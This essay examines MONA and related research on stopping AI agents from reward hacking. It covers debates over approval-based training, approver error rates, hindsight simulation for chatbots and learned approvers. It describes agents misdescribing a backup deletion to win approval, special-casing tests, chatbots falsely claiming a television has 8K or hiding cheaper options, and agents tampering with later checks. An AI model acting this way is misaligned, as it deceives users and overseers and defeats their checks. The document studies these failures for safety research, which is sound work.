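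A theorem in the MONA paper shows that if the approval equals the best future reward the agent could achieve, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for ordinary training. The paper presents this as proof that MONA can perform well. But the theorem also implies that if the reward has a flaw the agent can exploit, MONA finds a policy that exploits it.

Ngo also doubts that one-step training prevents an agent from manipulating its approver. He imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the approver has to predict the rest of the book, and the propaganda they predict may sway them. Ngo argues that if the approver can't predict the book in enough detail to be swayed, they also can't supervise other plans that depend on details, such as building a rocket with the right nuts and bolts.

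Shah, who later worked on MONA, agreed with Ngo that predicting an outcome is harder than observing it, that perfect approval would be equivalent to a perfect reward, and that an agent trained on single steps may still think far ahead. He defended imperfect approval by arguing that a small mistake in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan the best one available, whereas a small mistake in approval is unlikely to do so.

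His example was a boat in a racing game that learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person approving each action would not have approved the circling. More generally, many plans for earning a flawed reward involve gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, and an approver can refuse those steps when they come up.

Ngo answered that a supervisor who notices such behaviour can also penalise it through the reward. He also questioned what makes a mistake small, since one false belief about what leads to good results may affect an approver's scores for thousands of steps. By the end of the exchange, the two agreed that their main disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, especially if the approver had help from AI and was more capable than the agent.

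The MONA experiments give some support to both Shah and Ngo. When the score for the tests did not depend on how easily the code would pass them, one-step training prevented the hack. This fits Shah's view that an approver's imperfect standards can be safer than an exact estimate of future reward. In the trial run, the approval did estimate future reward, and the hack returned, as one would expect from Ngo's argument.

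Neither argument shows how well a realistic approver would perform. Ngo's equation shows that an equivalent reward exists, but not that a designer would think to write it. Designers usually reward results, while this reward includes the approver's opinion of every available action. Shah gives no way to compare the size of an error in approval with the size of an error in reward, and the MONA experiments did not test the two kinds of error at equal size.

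### Hacks completed in one step

One-step training can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the test-writing task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for long code removed the incentive to do this, but MONA did not. MONA also can't stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear, since a single flattering reply gets a high rating immediately.

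Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the approver scores it, but note that this makes single-step hacking more likely. For example, an agent trying to free disk space might propose deleting the last backup and describe it as an outdated copy. The approver would then score the deletion based on a false description, even though the score doesn't depend on any later result.

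Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent, because one action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation. They advise designers to make each step small enough that the approver can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable harm by itself. This is possible for many tasks. For example, an agent can submit a long program in parts or show a draft before it sends an email.

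Deleting the last backup is harder to divide because it takes a single command, and with the conversion pending, that command alone dooms the records. An approver who doesn't know about the conversion may score the command highly for freeing disk space. One-step training would then teach the agent to delete backups as effectively as it teaches it to write good tests.

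## How accurate an approver's foresight must be and where it can come from

An approver who doesn't know about the conversion will mispredict the effects of deleting the backup. Every real approver makes some mistakes like this, so Farquhar and colleagues used the camera environment to test how one-step training performs when the approver makes them.

### Noise in the camera environment

Farquhar and colleagues computed approval values from the one-box policy and added a random error to each, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε. The agent earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 per step, so at ε = 0.9 a typical error was nearly as large as the reward for a box.

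Such errors easily mislead a one-step agent because the exact approvals for stepping towards the goal and away from it differ by only about 0.02, as the two moves leave the agent just two steps apart in distance to the goal. With a longer horizon, the agent adds up the real rewards of its next few steps before it counts the approval. Once the hole is within reach, that sum includes the full point for the box, which can outweigh the noise.

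The results fit this explanation. The one-step agent performed the task more reliably when the approval was more accurate. With noisier approval, agents needed longer horizons to do well, which brought back the risk of hacking. Even with large noise, Farquhar and colleagues found horizons at which the agent performed well without hacking.

Farquhar and colleagues also removed the approval. Without it, the agents needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. The paper concludes that safety comes from the short horizon and competence from the approval. Bad approval can also be worse than none, perhaps because random errors sometimes raise the approval of a state on the way to the hack, such as one with a box in front of the camera.

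### Why a veto needs more accuracy

A mistaken approval often delays an agent by only a few steps. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah imagines an agent booking a restaurant table that clicks on "Menu" because the approver wasn't paying attention. The approver can then approve going back, and is unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. Shah expects such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

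If the approver lets the agent delete the last backup, there is no way back to approve. Suppose the approver misses each doomed step with probability m, and the agent proposes k such steps over its working life. If the misses are independent of each other, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

| Miss rate per doomed step | After 10 doomed steps | After 50 doomed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
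| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the chance of approving at least one of 50 doomed steps below 1%, the approver could miss only about one in 5,000. Anthropic's automated check, which blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, would have a 44% chance of letting at least one of five through.

Only doomed steps count towards k, so an agent that rarely proposes one doesn't need as accurate an approver. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because an approver who doesn't know that conversions run at night will miss every deletion that comes before one. Shared causes like this make a record with no misses more likely than the formula implies, but they also make misses cluster, and a second approver with the same gap in knowledge adds little protection.

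The formula can also be too optimistic because it treats m as fixed, whereas a learning agent may drift towards the steps its approver misjudges, as the Road Runner agent did with the Blocker. The errors in the camera environment had no such pattern, since they were random and averaged zero.

### When the agent's output sways the prediction

Some errors in an approver's foresight come from the agent itself. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots trained on human ratings. A person who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to predict how it will turn out, and bases that prediction partly on the advice itself. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making the person too optimistic.

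In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. The cheapest set costs $1,010, and its specification doesn't give a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings says the set has 8K resolution, and the customer buys it.

Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, s the true state of the world, and U(s, z) the benefit the customer can expect from acting on z when the world is s. Liang and colleagues compare two values:

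foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s, z)

Here b is the customer's belief, as shaped by the conversation, and P comes from a world model without access to the conversation. Suppose the television has 8K with probability 30%, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who fully believes the chatbot expects a benefit of 1, but the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but it cannot change the hindsight value of that purchase.

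In Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated customer makes a choice after the conversation, a world model generates the outcome, and an evaluator gives feedback only after that. They argue that the method can tolerate world-model errors that don't depend on the chatbot's output, because the chatbot has no incentive to exploit them.

They also prove a bound for evaluators who see N steps of consequences. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, ignoring everything after those steps changes the comparison between two chatbots by at most

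γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 3.1 for ten steps and 0.05 for fifty. It covers consequences beyond the evaluator's horizon, but not errors in the simulation.

In the experiments, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, the evaluator and the world. The utility of a purchase was −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. With immediate feedback, a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the smaller model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately.

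Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
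| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the strongest evidence for their case. People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they saw the results, so asking them to predict more carefully might not have helped.

Hindsight removes only the deceptions that the outcome exposes. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks. Because the simulated outcome included nothing about the other dishwashers, the evaluator had no reason to give the chatbot a lower rating.

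A rare disaster causes a similar problem. An evaluator who sees one simulated night after the backup is deleted will almost always see the conversion succeed, so the deletion will look harmless. Someone would have to include the failure in the simulation deliberately, which requires knowing that it matters.

### The reply about multi-step plans

Farquhar and colleagues respond that Liang and colleagues address a single-step hack, in which one pleasing reply earns a high rating. They object that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacks, as approval based on a trial run did in their own loan experiment. For future systems more capable than people, they think it is safer to keep relying on the approver's foresight and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving evaluators better assistance.

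The shopping experiments don't test this objection. The chatbot does nothing after the customer chooses, and it can't change a television's resolution. An agent on a server can change what the evaluator will see. If it has simplified the nightly check, a faithful simulation has to include the simplified check, and will show a report that the records are intact. The outcome then loses the independence from the agent's behaviour that was the reason for trusting it.

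Under MONA, by contrast, the agent still gains from persuading the approver that the current step is useful, and the approver has only a prediction to check that claim against. Hindsight therefore helps when a reply is misleading but the agent can't tamper with its result, while MONA helps when early steps in a plan would corrupt later evidence. An agent that deletes the backup and calls it an outdated copy is misleading the approver in a single step, but showing the evaluator a successful conversion wouldn't expose this.

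### Learning from earlier incidents

An approver can learn to predict from past outcomes. For example, before approving a deletion, an operator who has read about the PocketOS deletion may check whether the API delays deletions. That judgement depends on the outcome of someone else's action, but the score for this afternoon's step doesn't change with what happens on the operator's own server tonight.

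An outcome judge's score depends on tonight's events, so the agent has an incentive to control them. Learning from earlier incidents creates no such incentive, because the agent's present action can't affect those incidents.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses hospital records to show how much foresight a program can gain from past outcomes. The records covered 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. For each four-hour step, the program considered 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure.

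A patient's state is a *dead-end* if death is certain whatever the doctors do from then on. A dead-end is closer to a bad prefix than to a doomed one, because a patient in a doomed state might still survive by luck.

To find such states, they gave a learning program a reward of −1 for each death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. If Q(s, a) is the best expected return after treatment a in state s, then −Q(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that later treatment could still achieve. Jansen and colleagues' shields use the same quantity but compute it from a model. A state is a dead-end if this probability is 1 for every treatment, and it is in the winning region if the probability is 0 for at least one. Any other state is doomed but not bad. Nearly every patient in intensive care is probably in such a state, so a test that accepted only the winning region would be useless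 here.

Fatemi and colleagues instead limit how often a policy may choose each treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to death even under the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. If death is certain, the policy must never choose it. A second program estimates the chance of recovery as a cross-check.

With real records, the program can only estimate these values. Fatemi and colleagues raised a red flag when the estimated risk of death passed 25% and the estimated chance of recovery fell below 75%. They used the median over all treatments because estimates for rarely tried ones can be badly wrong. They tested the flags on 2,942 patients whose records they kept out of training. Red flags that lasted more than eight hours occurred in 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of the survivors. In patients whose first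 flag came midway through their stay, the estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before that flag.

Forty-eight hours before the end of the record, the program flagged 2.7% of the patients who died, and 0.2% of those who survived, as being in a dead-end. If these rates apply to the whole test group of 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors, the program flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived, and those five were not in a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead-ends or using them to withhold treatment.

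*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) describes a later version that lets the user set how much risk to tolerate. This version gave warnings ten hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%.

Medical records contain only the treatments that doctors chose, so they can't show whether a patient who died could have been saved. Doctors also treat sicker patients differently, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of the condition that prompted it. Some recorded deaths followed a decision to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues had not yet tested their method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review the treatments it advised against.

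### Retraining on the agent's own results

The hospital program was trained on the work of doctors who had never seen its flags. Suppose a hospital trains an agent to get good scores from the program and retrains the program every month on the agent's patients. No score depends on what happens to the patient it is about, but the retraining makes next month's scores depend on this month's outcomes.

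The records used by Fatemi and colleagues count discharge from intensive care as recovery. If the agent could also decide on discharges, it would discharge some patients too early, and they would be recorded as recoveries. After retraining on these records, the program would rate the steps leading to early discharge more highly, and the agent would take them more often. Nobody would have planned this, and each round of one-step training would look legitimate by itself.

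In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward that some expert policy would earn, the resulting agent earns at least as much as the expert. They offer this as an advantage over imitating the expert. But a designer could then measure the new agent's future rewards, use them as the next approval, and repeat. This loop is *policy iteration*, a standard reinforcement learning method. In a small problem with exact measurements, it ends with a policy that earns the highest reward available, including any reward the agent can get by hacking.

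An approver that learns from outcomes can start as a predictor and gradually become an outcome judge. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues rule out step scores that designers derive from outcomes. Designers could reduce the problem by keeping the approver fixed while the agent trains and by teaching it from incidents involving other systems. Someone must still check that recorded successes were real. The Blocker avoided this difficulty by learning from a person's decisions to block, though it copied that person's mistakes.

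### Approval learned from recorded runs

The classifiers that Heath tested in the camera environment in March 2026 are an example of learned approval. His software can supply five kinds of approval:

- the exact values;
- the exact values with noise;
- deliberately misspecified values;
- the output of classifiers trained on recorded runs;
- the output of the same classifiers after *calibration*, which adjusts their probabilities to match observed frequencies.

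The learned kinds use two simple classifiers, which both take the time, the state and the action as input. One estimates the probability that the run will turn out as intended, and the other estimates the probability that it will end in a hack. The approval is the first estimate minus the second. The classifiers learn from other runs, so their foresight comes from earlier incidents, not from the outcome of the current run.

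Heath varied the horizon (one or four steps), the number of training examples (512 or 2,048) and the length of training. None of the learned approvals led to the frequent hacking seen in ordinary training. The best run used calibrated classifiers and a one-step horizon, and had no hacks but a success rate of only 11.9%.

That run lasted 1,536 steps, or about 30 episodes at the 50-step limit, whereas the original agents had trained for about a million. The agent had little chance to learn the task, let alone the hack. Heath points out that the approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, and that longer training could produce either competence or hacking. Most of his results also come from a single run per setting.

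The design also has a limitation that longer training would not remove. The second classifier can learn to recognise hacks only if someone has already labelled some recorded runs as hacks. Labelling them is easy in a four-by-four grid with a known trick. But MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody has recognised, and those would have no labels.
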